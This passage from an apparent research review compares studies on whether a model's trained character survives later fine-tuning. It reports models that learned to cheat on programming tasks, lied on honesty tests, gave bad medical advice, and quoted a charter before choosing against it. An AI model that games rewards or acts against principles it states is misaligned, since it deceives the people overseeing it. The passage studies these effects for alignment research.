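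Some of the character survived in behaviour that the later training did not reward. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks. After the training on harmful requests, they lied barely more than before on a test of honesty, while the original model's lying increased. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, but the preference for America often weakened, even when nothing in the later training opposed it. These results come from one model of modest size, with a single character-training run for each constitution.

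### Why other studies found more persistence, or less

The results of other studies look contradictory until we compare what each one trained and what came afterwards.

| Study | Source of the character | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents and example answers | RL for harmless behaviour | Advantage lasted |
| OpenAI | Documents | SFT and RL on reasoning | Effect mostly faded |
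| Jagadeesh and colleagues | RL on good traits | Bad medical advice | Broader behaviour held up fairly well |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents | Examples, 2% of them favouring the opposite motive | Behaviour changed sharply |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Documents, example answers and RL | RL for breaking the rules | Rewarded behaviour took over |

In the most favourable case, the later training pushed in the same direction as the character. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had read documents about the constitution, and gave them all the same RL against harmful behaviour. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better throughout. So the RL didn't remove the character, but it never rewarded behaviour that went against the character either. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from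 learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

OpenAI's later training on reasoning neither supported nor opposed the character. On most chat tests, further RL improved behaviour whichever documents the model had read, and had more effect than the documents did. In another experiment, a similar loss followed ordinary chat training. Models that had read 3,000 documents about compassion for animals scored 77% on a test of that compassion, compared with 40% for models trained on example answers, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Evidently, a trait can fade because later training never uses it, as the preference for America did.

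Jagadeesh and colleagues trained the character through RL. They replaced 5% of an ordinary RL mixture with realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and business, and rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations did not produce the gains, so they depended on rewarding those traits.

They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. On two tests of medical answers, its scores fell by an average of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.33 for a model without the trait training. On three broader tests of behaviour, its scores fell by 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the other model. As in Khursheed and colleagues' experiments, the later training changed the behaviour it targeted but left much of the model's other behaviour unchanged.

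The comparison model had been through no RL, so a long run of ordinary RL might have given the same protection. A separate test compared a trait-trained model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary RL, but it tested resistance to prompts, which is easier than resisting a change to the weights. When a prompt told both models to play a careless medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on health questions fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt to play a careful adviser improved both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trait training hadn't simply made the model ignore prompts.

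The trading clerks of Baines and colleagues, whose character came only from documents and ambiguous examples, had the least protection. The method of later training also mattered. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma, reading the charter raised how often the model followed it by 34 percentage points when it learned the ambiguous assignments through SFT, but by only 8 when it learned them through RL without reasoning. When the model reasoned before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

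Rules can weaken even when no training example contradicts them. In a second invented world, Baines and colleagues taught models a fictional version of Python with eight unusual rules. As training continued on examples that used four of the rules, the models followed those four more and more often and the other four less often.

The researchers also varied how much more the charter's preferred crew cost. Models trained only on ambiguous assignments kept following the charter as that crew became more expensive. Once 2% of the assignments had favoured profit, the models still followed the charter when the extra cost was small, but did so less often as it rose. A test in which good behaviour costs nothing could easily miss that change.
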